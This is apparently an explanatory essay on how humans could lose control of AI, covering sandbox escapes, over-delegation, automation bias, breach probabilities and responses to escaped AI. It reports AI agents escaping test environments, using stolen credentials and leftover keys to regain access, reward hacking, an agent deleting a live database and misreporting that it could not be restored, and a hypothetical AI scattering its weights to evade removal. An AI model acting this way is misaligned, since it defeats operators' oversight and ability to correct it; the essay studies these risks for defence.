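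Human error is the most common recorded cause of possible exposures in high-containment laboratories. Lynn Klotz, a critic of research on dangerous pathogens, examined two sets of American incident reports for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019 and found that human error accounted for 67% of possible exposures in one set and 79% in the other. Most of these exposures infected nobody, so the percentages are better evidence of how safeguards fail than of how often a pathogen escapes.

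A laboratory escape in 2004 closely resembles the AI incidents. The SARS virus infected researchers at a virology institute in Beijing, and investigators traced the outbreak to virus that staff had treated and wrongly believed to be inactive. Nine people fell ill and one died. As in Anthropic's tests, staff trusted a safeguard without checking that it had worked.

In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus infected cattle near Pirbright in England, probably after leaking from damaged drains on a site that a research institute shared with a vaccine company. People at the site had known for years that the drains needed repair, but the organisations involved had not agreed on who would pay. When two organisations share a barrier, each can easily assume that maintaining it is the other's job.

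The comparison is limited because a pathogen does not search for gaps. The virus at Pirbright went where the water carried it, so a crack in a dry pipe would have done no harm. A capable AI agent, however, may try every connection it can find. Frontier Security drew this lesson from Kimi K3, warning that if a path to the internet exists, "a sufficiently capable agent will find it" (quoted in Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*).

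An agent that searches for a gap in a barrier can be much more likely to get through than something that meets the barrier by chance. Suppose a flawed barrier lets through one attempt in a thousand. Something that meets it by chance ten times has about a 1% chance of getting through. An agent that makes 1,900 attempts, roughly the number of actions in Mythos 5's run, has about an 85% chance, even if it learns nothing from its failures. Laboratory accident rates therefore probably understate how quickly an agent would find a similar gap. The comparison with laboratory accidents also overstates the danger in one respect, because an escaped virus can reproduce without anyone's help, while none of Anthropic's models copied itself out and each attack depended on a run that the company could end.

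Defenders can also use AI agents to find weaknesses in containment. Anthropic now asks its partners to have a model look for ways out of the sandbox before testing begins. The model works under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and is told to stop and report if it finds a way out. This may reveal gaps that people using a checklist would miss, although a misaligned model might not report everything it finds.

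## Over-delegation: giving up control without being deceived

Over-delegation is harder to correct than a misconfigured sandbox. People usually fix a sandbox once they learn it is open, but those who widen an AI's authority do so knowingly and often for good reasons. The freight company dropped its approval step after eight months of good work from the agent. Enough decisions like this could lead to passive loss of control, in which people give up effective oversight by relying on AI for decisions.

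### How delegation becomes hard to reverse

The freight company could reach that point in five steps.

1. **AI does the task better or more cheaply.** The agent fixes billing faults in minutes that used to take an engineer a day. Competition starts here, because rivals can rent the same agent and cut their prices. The process stops if the agent proves unreliable, or if the law reserves the work for people.
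2. **The company widens the agent's access and authority.** An agent that waits for permission loses much of its speed, so a company that makes it wait falls behind one that does not. Customers, insurers or regulators could still insist on limits.
3. **Review becomes a formality.** The agent makes more changes than the engineers can read, and nearly all the ones they do read are fine. Reviewers' salaries are a visible cost and the accidents they prevent are not, so a company under pressure hires too few. It could instead cap the agent's output at what its staff can check.
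4. **Skills and alternatives decay.** The engineers who understood the billing system leave, and their successors never learn it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect this to begin early, because people stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace. Regular practice without the AI would slow the decay, but rivals who skip it save money.
5. **Withdrawal becomes too costly.** Switching the agent off would stop invoices for months while competitors took the customers. Managers therefore put up with behaviour they would once have refused. They can still withdraw if they kept a fallback or can survive the interruption.

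The first two steps are ordinary automation and are often beneficial. The danger comes mainly from the third and fourth together, because a company that has stopped checking and lost the skills may not notice a problem, and cannot do much about it if it does.

Regulators have a reason to intervene at the third step even if every company behaves sensibly. Suppose a reviewer costs $100,000 a year and removes a 1% annual risk of an accident that would cost the company $2 million and other people $20 million. The reviewer prevents an expected loss of $20,000 a year for the company, and $220,000 for the company and other people combined. The company therefore gains by dropping the reviewer, although society as a whole loses.

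### Whether the AI has to be misaligned

The main accounts of this danger disagree about whether anything has to be wrong with the AI. An early one, *What failure looks like* (2019) by the researcher Paul Christiano, has two parts. The first starts from the fact that trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crime, and badly for goals they cannot, such as preventing crime. Machine learning makes the measurable goals much easier to pursue. A police force that uses AI to lower the number of complaints might end up suppressing them. People would correct the measures for a while, but eventually this would become too complex for them and they would hand it over to AI as well. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

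In the second part, training also produces some AI systems that seek influence. While people could still recover from losing them, these systems are useful and look harmless, because behaving well is a good way to gain influence. Their incentives change once society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover from many systems failing together. A war or a natural disaster might then set off a cascade of failures. In this version, passive loss of control creates the conditions for active loss of control.

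Christiano describes both parts as what happens if nobody solves intent alignment, the problem of getting an AI to try to do what its operators want. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could lose its influence even if every AI did what its operator asked. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does the work, that dependence weakens, and voting or consumer choice may not be enough to keep institutions serving people. Their closest real example is the "rentier state", a government funded by oil revenue rather than taxes, which tends to be less answerable to its citizens.

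Obvious remedies can make this worse. A government could tax AI profits and share out the money, but its citizens would then depend on the state at a time when it needed them less and less. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, where people are comfortable but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, where they struggle to meet basic needs.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) gives a shorter argument. In it, AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people give them most decisions. The systems also take some decisions that nobody gave them, by manipulating situations. Humans therefore lose control of the future, and the future is bad by human standards. The manipulation belongs to active loss of control, but the argument does not depend on it.

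The last step is harder to defend, because the future would not have to be bad if the systems decided as people would want on reflection. The argument therefore depends on either misaligned AI or a reason, like the one Kulveit and colleagues give, why obedient systems could together produce a bad result. AI Impacts also lists the counterargument that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at some task. For example, a driver who relies on a navigation program to find a better route still chooses the destination.

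| Account | What goes wrong | Does it need misaligned AI? |
|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, first part | AI pursues measurable targets that drift away from what people care about | Yes, though no AI has to seek power |
| *What failure looks like*, second part | Influence-seeking systems behave well until people cannot recover | Yes |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop depending on people, and so stop serving them | No |
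| AI Impacts | Better decision-makers end up with most decisions | Not for the handover, but probably for the bad outcome |

The scenario in which people lose control without any AI being misaligned is in one respect the most worrying, because neither better alignment nor a better sandbox would prevent it. It is also the most speculative. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Nobody can run an experiment on disempowering a whole society, so the available evidence concerns the middle steps of the process, inside particular companies and professions.

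### How well people check what AI does

Automation bias affects experts as well as beginners. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced group rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group rated 80% and 20% correctly.

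Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a controlled test of how well people supervise an AI agent. Claude Code is a coding agent that originally asked its user to approve each command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study, and in each session swapped the command in one approval request for a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

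Anthropic was about to replace most approval requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so an engineer guarding a live system would probably do better than 13.6%. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

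People catch a much larger share of threats when they expect them. Alex Wauters, a software developer, published a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports that players missed a third of the threats across more than 40,000 games. About 34% of the game's commands were threats, whereas a real user might see hundreds of safe commands in a row. The comparison is rough because the players and commands differed from Anthropic's, but it fits a common finding that people miss rare targets more often than frequent ones in tasks such as baggage screening.

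In real use, people approve almost everything coding agents ask to do. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of requests, up from 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports 97.1% for Amazon's coding agent over one week. These figures are weaker evidence of carelessness than they look, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9%.

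Users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with approval requests disabled, as they do 13.4% of Kiro sessions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it about 750 times. Even careful users may check the wrong thing. In a survey of 203 users described in CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026), 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved some kinds of action without a close look.

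Some of these users have probably changed how they supervise rather than given up. Experienced users interrupt Claude Code in about 9% of turns, and newer users in 5%. Users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but 3% of its individual requests. Approving a plan and stepping in when something looks wrong may be a better use of attention than approving every command, but it offers less protection against a command that does permanent damage before anyone can react.

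In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using it to build an application. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) counts 11 warnings in capital letters that the agent had ignored. The agent also wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. The agent disobeyed, but it could delete the data only because a tool for developing software had permission to alter the live database. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones.

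### The limits of adding reviewers

Suppose a company's agents make 2,000 requests a day and a reviewer needs 20 seconds to read each one. Reading them all takes about 11.1 hours. One reviewer working eight hours can read 1,440, which leaves 560, or 28%, unread.

A second reviewer would close that gap, but reviewers can miss dangerous requests even when they read them. If they refuse 13.6% of the dangerous requests they read, as Anthropic's testers did, one reviewer stops about 10% of all dangerous requests and two stop 13.6%, so paying a second reviewer adds less than four percentage points. When the agents' output doubles, the two reviewers will again leave 28% of requests unread.

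The company might do better by having an AI approve routine requests and pass the 100 most doubtful to a person, who could then spend almost five minutes on each. Claude Code and Kiro now work roughly like this. This is a sensible use of scarce attention, but it moves trust from one AI to another, because a dangerous request that the filter misjudges never reaches the person. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with examples designed to fool it, 7% got through even after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier. An AI reviewer may also share the agent's blind spots. The monitor that Anthropic tested on Mythos 5's malware attack missed nearly all of it when it could read the model's justifications.

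### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence that heavy delegation can go well comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 196,212 proposed code changes by 802 developers at a medium-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features.

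Review changed much more. The total number of proposed changes grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of changes with no human reviewer grew about ninefold, because their share rose from 11% to 32% while the total roughly tripled.

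The company therefore reached the third step without any measurable loss of quality. This counts against the idea that less thorough review quickly leads to disaster. But He and colleagues warn that their measures cover only a short period and miss some defects and maintenance problems. The company was also an unusually favourable place to try AI. Managers had chosen a target that measured the gain in output but not the fall in the share of code that people read.

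*SWE-chat* (2026) is a collection of about 18,000 sessions with coding agents in public software projects. The share of sessions in which agents wrote at least 99% of the code that users kept rose from 18.3% in February 2026 to 52.6% in early September. Code from such sessions introduced 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per thousand lines as code people wrote themselves. Yet users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of the turns analysed. Many users were therefore still judging the agents' work, even when they left the writing to them.

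### Whether skills decay

The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. The highly experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

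A fall of six percentage points within months is large, and the doctors had not stopped practising. But the study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. It also cannot show whether the doctors would regain the skill if they went back to working without AI, which matters most in judging whether people could take back a delegated task.

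Software engineers report similar worries. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. Some worried that relying on Claude may erode the skills they need to supervise it. One said that when output comes so easily, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something". These are opinions from people with an unusual job, and nobody tested whether their skills had declined.

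### Whether people would take control back

Replit's response to the deletion supports the hopeful view that companies withdraw authority when delegation fails. Regulators can limit delegation across a whole industry. They still require two pilots on large airliners, although some manufacturers and airlines have pushed to fly with one for part of a journey. The rule has survived competition because it applies to every airline.

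That works best when failures are visible. Plane crashes are public, but a company can slowly lose understanding without any event for anyone to investigate. Christiano adds that a society good at fixing small failures may never get a medium-sized one as a warning. He also expects countries that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI as stopgaps, because the more people have to give up under a limit, the more they gain by getting round it. The aviation rule suggests they may be too pessimistic where countries agree on a standard, but a country might lose far more by giving up AI than an airline does by paying for two pilots.

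People can revoke authority they have delegated, at least in principle. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why this might fail in an imagined world that had handed its work to 100 billion AI workers. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the system would be powerful enough to stop them from undoing the change. Almost all the "people" doing anything, counting the AI workers, would not want it undone. This is a good reason to doubt that a society could reverse delegation at that stage, but it doesn't apply to a company that could restore an approval step tomorrow. The freight company could test whether it can still take back control by turning the agent off for a day and seeing whether its staff can still send invoices.

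Another objection is that much delegation is wise. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. Users chose their own settings, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap. But if the classifier is more reliable than a tired person, requiring manual approval reduces safety.

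People can often supervise results without supervising each decision, as they do when they judge self-driving cars by their accident rates. This works when failures are common enough to count and none of them is catastrophic. An AI that has made 10,000 decisions without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, which might be acceptable for invoices but intolerable for decisions that could each kill thousands of people. A good record is also poor evidence of future safety if the AI would behave differently once it had more power, as in the second part of Christiano's account.

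### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about how much authority people should eventually hand over. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills attributed this account to people familiar with internal discussions.

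Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

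Leaders of two rival companies disagreed without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the expectation of a handover "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", and added that not everyone who expects one thinks it would be good.

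Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He added that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he says he would not hand governing to AI, but that more autonomy in tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug could save many lives. He also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". According to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026), Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him.

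Each side had commercial reasons for what it said, since all of these companies sell agents that do more work with less supervision each year, and Anthropic had listed its shares the week before. Their positions were closer than the headlines suggested. None of them proposed letting AI govern or stopping task automation.

Amodei's distinction answers the charge that he wants AI to rule, but not the argument by Kulveit and colleagues that people could lose their influence over government and the economy by handing over tasks one at a time. The distinction is hardest to maintain in AI development. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September, which speeds up work on the next model. Writing each piece of that code is a separate task, but together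 these tasks help determine what later systems will be like and how well people can oversee them. Amodei said it may make sense to limit how far AI can develop more powerful AI on its own.

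## Which assumptions the conclusion needs, and what follows a breach

A misaligned AI needs only one way past its barriers, but to leave human control for good it must also succeed at every step after the breach. Each of those steps lowers the chance of a lasting loss of control, even though having more possible routes makes a breach more likely. Ruling out one route may therefore weaken the argument only slightly, but showing that the AI could not complete one of the later steps could defeat it.

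### How the chances combine

Suppose that in any one year a company's AI has a 2% chance of getting past an important barrier by persuading someone, a 5% chance by technical means, and a 10% chance through human error. These figures are invented. If the three are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 83.8%, so the chance of at least one breach is 16.2%. Eliminating the persuasion risk would lower that to 14.5%.

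The table shows what closing each route would achieve. The last column assumes that the chances stay the same each year and that the years are independent.

| Route closed | Chance of a breach in one year | Chance of a breach in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 83% |
| Persuasion | 14.5% | 79% |
| Technical escape | 11.8% | 72% |
| Human error | 6.9% | 51% |

The sum excludes over-delegation because it may involve no breach. A company that delegates too much to an AI either makes persuasion, technical escape or human error more likely, or loses effective oversight while every barrier stays in place.

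Real breaches would not be independent. An understaffed security team may misconfigure networks, install updates late and approve requests without reading them, which makes all three kinds of breach more likely in the same year. If the yearly chances stay at 2%, 5% and 10% but the breaches cluster in bad years, more years pass without any. With those yearly chances, the chance of at least one breach in a year must be between 10% and 17%. It is 10% if the two rarer kinds happen only in years that also have a breach through human error, and 17% if no two kinds ever happen in the same year.

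They make far more difference to the steps after a breach. Suppose an escaped AI has a 30% chance of evading or withstanding the people looking for it, a 20% chance of gaining enough resources to keep going, and a 10% chance of resisting removal. Multiplying these gives 0.6%. With a 16.2% yearly chance of a breach, the chance of a lasting loss of control is then about 0.1% a year.

But multiplying is correct only if each figure is the chance of success at that step given success at the earlier ones. An AI clever enough to evade its pursuers would probably also be better than most at earning money and hiding copies of itself. If every AI able to resist removal could also manage the other two steps, the chance after a breach would be 10%, about 17 times higher. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". People split an event into many steps and guess a modest chance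 for each one separately, so the product is far too small.

The calculation helps identify which assumptions make the most difference. It is not a forecast, because nobody has the records needed to estimate these probabilities and the answer depends on which barriers count as important. For example, several developers had breaches in 2026, so 10% would be much too low for human error if every badly configured test counted.

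### Whether the argument needs superhuman persuasion

On these figures, a breach doesn't require superhuman persuasion, because an AI that could never persuade anyone would still be nearly as likely to get out. That result depends partly on the choice of 2%. If an AI could persuade any gatekeeper, the chance of a breach would approach 100% and the other routes would hardly matter.

Persuasion may matter more to what happens after a breach. A configuration error might give a model a few hours of internet access, whereas a person persuaded to side with an AI might carry its weights out of the building and keep helping it. Suppose that 5% of breaches by persuasion lead to a lasting loss of control, compared with 1% of technical escapes and 0.1% of breaches through human error. Persuasion would then cause more than 60% of the lasting losses, despite causing the fewest breaches. Operators would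 be wrong to ignore it just because it adds little to the chance of a breach.

Writers who expect humanity to lose control usually name several routes. Amadori and colleagues found that experts have proposed escape from technical boundaries, growing reliance and manipulation, among other routes. The argument Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) doesn't depend on the AI-box games, for which Yudkowsky is best known in this debate. Their online supplement, *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, argues that any channel that makes an AI useful also lets it cause harm. They think a sufficiently smart AI could probably manipulate a paranoid gatekeeper, but they complain that people often take this to be the case against boxing.

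They imagine an AI that can talk only to Alice, who is supposed to build the technology it invents. She has to carry out many steps she doesn't fully understand, so the AI in effect acts through her. She breaks no rule and nobody has to persuade her, so the example is closer to over-delegation than to persuasion. It is most convincing for inventions that no human can check. It is less convincing for much of the work agents do now, such as repairing billing software, because people can test the result.

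Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, removes the more speculative assumptions to see whether any danger remains. Its imagined AI cannot manipulate people better than the most skilled human con artist, build advanced nanotechnology or improve itself much. It does have fast reactions and perfect memory, and it can make plans too complex for people. The essay concludes that such an AI would still pose plenty of risk. However, it also assumes that safety research has failed and that someone has given the AI the goal of making Earth uninhabitable, so the argument is only about whether an AI could win if it tried.

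A forum post, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, argues that an AI would need to be only a little more persuasive than people to gain power, since some politicians have become dictators without superhuman help. Those cases show that such power is attainable but not how often an attempt would succeed, because most would-be dictators fail. The post says the AI could back several ambitious politicians at once and concentrate on those who made progress. It also reports a friend's objection that societies, unlike software, notice strange events and push back.

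One commenter asks what the AI would do with its power if it still needed people to run everything. Another replies that it would speed up the building of robots until it no longer needed people. The Spectator reports that Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a new superintelligence to need humans at first. People would therefore have some time to change their minds while the AI still depended on them to survive.

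### Whether it needs unlimited ability

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews the book and argues that a misaligned superhuman AI might still fail because "intelligence is not the same as power". In the book's story, an AI called Sable gets round its safeguards, steals its own weights, runs an unmonitored copy, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic, all before it becomes a true superintelligence. Kraus points out that people could make each of these steps harder. Better security might keep the weights inside the company and the pathogens inside the laboratories, and cheap AI models could check everything Sable wrote for signs of malice.

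Kraus also finds it implausible that the world would be as unprepared as it is in the book. When the story begins, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its developer does no real safety testing and intelligence agencies blame human hackers for its attacks. The real world was better prepared, as Kraus had expected. By late 2026, governments and companies were testing models for dangerous behaviour, and Hugging Face had correctly attributed an attack to autonomous AI agents before it knew whose they were.

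In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can use ordinary controls to limit an AI's power, meaning its ability to change its environment, however capable it is. Operators can give it only the access a task requires, audit and monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to make an AI prove itself on minor work before trusting it with anything important. They also want society to become better able to absorb failures and recover from them. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few organisations, partly because that would create single points of failure.

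Yudkowsky and Soares reply, with good reason, that an intelligent adversary will look for the one case a defence does not cover. They also argue that tests on an AI too weak to kill everyone reveal little about one strong enough to do so. An AI waiting for a better opportunity would also do well on minor work. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, before anyone had to decide whether the model deserved trust, so a rule requiring models to earn trust before release would not have prevented it.

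One point in favour of ordinary controls is that they ended that attack, when companies withdrew credentials and stopped machines. Kraus also sees no clear reason to expect a sharp break between AI systems that people can safely study and ones that could defeat humanity. If AI abilities grow gradually, people should experience failures they can survive before one they cannot. The events of 2026 fit this so far, but they show that a warning is not always enough. OpenAI's staff saw several signs of trouble and let the tests continue, which fits the claim by Yudkowsky and Soares that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks".

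In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) questions whether greater intelligence brings control at all. Humans are powerful mainly because they share discoveries and build on them, so we should not expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to match a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and adding the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann did not drastically shorten it. Power also depends on money, allies, legal rights and trust, which people can refuse to give an AI.

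This argument is persuasive for a single, slightly superhuman AI, but less so for large numbers of AI systems working together. Grace agrees that AI systems as capable as a million human civilisations could probably take over, and guesses that AI will be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents pooled their discoveries within days, much as people do in Grace's account. They also used stolen credentials to get access that people had not chosen to give them, though people could still take all their access away.

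Grace's most awkward objection is that the argument seems to prove too much. Corporations also pursue goals that differ from the public's, seek power and can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to end humanity. A natural reply is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or report wrongdoing. Grace answers that this should then be an explicit premise. Adding it would strengthen the argument but also make it depend on how much work companies hand over to AI. None of the OpenAI agents alerted a human, which is a little evidence that AI workers would be a weaker check than people.

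Grace concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern but sees no way to be confident of catastrophe. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call human extinction "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival, though they say the book's title does not claim complete certainty. These positions require very different assumptions about what follows a breach. If an escaped AI must complete three steps, it needs about a 96.5% chance at each to have a 90% chance overall, but only about 21.5% at each to have a 1% chance overall. The critics are therefore right that near-certainty requires close to unlimited ability, but an AI with less ability could still pose a risk large enough to worry about.

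### How strong the evidence is for the AI's abilities

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues graded the published evidence that AI systems have the abilities the argument depends on. They took eight properties from earlier accounts of how people might lose control of AI and chose 19 studies that each tested at least one. Some studies tested several, so there were 25 assessments, and three of the researchers scored each one on three kinds of validity.

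- Construct validity is about whether a test measures what it is supposed to. A model may recognise a public test because it has memorised it, without understanding its own situation.
- Content validity is about whether the test covers the whole property. Copying files, for example, is only one part of autonomous replication.
- External validity is about whether the result would hold in real use.

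The possible scores were "reasonable", "caution" and "insufficient". One "insufficient" made a study's evidence speculative. Otherwise, two or more scores of "reasonable" made it strong, and fewer made it weak. Uuk and colleagues combined the results for each property, then checked how the ratings would change if they scored more strictly or more leniently.

| Property | Assessments | Rating | Stricter scoring | More lenient scoring |
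|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting alone) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal the developers did not intend) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
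| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

These labels grade the evidence and are not probabilities. The persuasion rating means that both studies found some persuasive ability but had important limitations. One was the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, and one of its conclusions has since had to be withdrawn. The much larger 2026 experiments would probably strengthen the rating.

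Autonomous replication is labelled "speculative" because the two studies had different results. The Fudan team's agents copied themselves, while models tested on RepliBench fell short on tasks that replication would require. These results are compatible, since the Fudan agents already had their own weights and somewhere to put them. The single label doesn't show that models at that time could do the easy part of replication but probably not all of it.

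The scale also does little to distinguish the properties from one another. Nearly 79% of the individual scores were "caution", and no study scored "reasonable" for external validity, so most positive results were rated weakly plausible. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that better evidence may be impossible to get for the most dangerous properties, because responsible researchers cannot release an AI to find out whether it survives. They did not combine the eight ratings into an estimate for loss of control, since nobody has a tested account of how the properties interact.

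All the systems in these studies date from mid-2025 or earlier. The study also excludes delegation, so its ratings do not apply to containment failures in which people hand over control.

The incidents of 2026 provide some of the missing real-world evidence, because models acted against real organisations without anyone asking them to. They are most relevant to reward hacking, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how an automated scorer worked. In one of the two older studies of reward hacking, models rewrote their own reward function in under 1% of trials, after training that encouraged milder cheating. The incidents should also strengthen the ratings for agency and strategic deception, because some of the attacks lasted a long time and Mythos 5 used false identities against software developers.

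The evidence on situational awareness is mixed. Newer models often suspect they are being tested, but Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation, and OpenAI's agents spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. The incidents are not evidence of self-preservation, since some agents volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs. Nor are they evidence of replication, because no agent is known to have copied its weights. Palisade Research's 2026 experiments, in which agents hacked a server and installed a working model there, are more relevant to the replication rating, although the targets were easy.

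Incidents are also limited as evidence because they have no control group and come to light only if someone looks for them. They show that a model can do something under particular conditions, often with safeguards switched off, but not how often models would do it under other conditions.

### What the AI has to do after a breach

People lose control for good only if an escaped AI goes unnoticed or survives being noticed, gains the resources to run without its developer, and resists removal. Going unnoticed for a while is fairly easy. OpenAI took about 11 days to realise that its agents were back on the internet, and one of Anthropic's incidents went undetected from January to August. But Anthropic's model was gone long before anyone discovered the incident. Going undetected gives an AI a lasting advantage only if it uses the time to become harder to remove.

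Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable AI has escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify. One company or a few data centres may be able to stop it then, but they can't once it has copies in many places. The AI would therefore need to find chips and a source of money quickly. No experiment has yet shown a leading model supporting itself for long outside its developer's systems.

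Fast detection is crucial during this period, but Gruetzemacher's framework deliberately leaves out detection and the verification of alarms. Gruetzemacher states that a response should still work if both are poor. That is believable for measures such as isolating one machine, which do little harm if the alarm is false, but hard to believe for the most drastic measures, which Gruetzemacher says require extremely high confidence that the threat is real.

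### Stopping an escaped AI and removing it

Gruetzemacher proposes stopping an AI by cutting off the data centres, networks, robots, factories and power it depends on. The right method depends on whether the AI is resisting control. If AI systems have started to interact in a harmful way by accident, breaking the connection between them may be enough. Automatic circuit breakers can do this, just as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. An AI that is resisting will adapt, so people have to apply increasingly strong measures and keep each one in place until they are sure it has worked.

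| Severity | Against an AI that resists | Against an accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Monitor more closely and isolate particular systems | Use automatic off-switches, sandboxes and human checkpoints |
| Class 1 | Cut off networks and computing power, with international help | Order emergency shutdowns and divide up national networks |
| Class 2 | Shut down power and production, despite catastrophic harm | Coordinate shutdowns across several countries |

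The attack on Hugging Face required only Class 0 measures in response. Gruetzemacher gives a similar example of that class, in which an agent in a data centre spreads malware using previously unknown flaws until its operators detect it and shut it down. The damage could be severe, but nobody would have to switch off anything that society depends on.

Stopping an AI does not remove it, so if people restore the networks while copies remain, they face the same threat again. Gruetzemacher calls the removal step neutralisation and describes how an AI might prevent it. Before people act, the AI splits its weights among thousands of home devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the program detects that the emergency is over, it reassembles the AI. Getting into that many devices would take long preparation, and the reassembled AI might run very slowly, but it would know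 what went wrong the first time.

Something similar happened at OpenAI on a much smaller scale, when later agents used key material left behind by earlier ones to become administrators again. OpenAI had missed this material, which it needed to remove, even though it controlled every machine involved.

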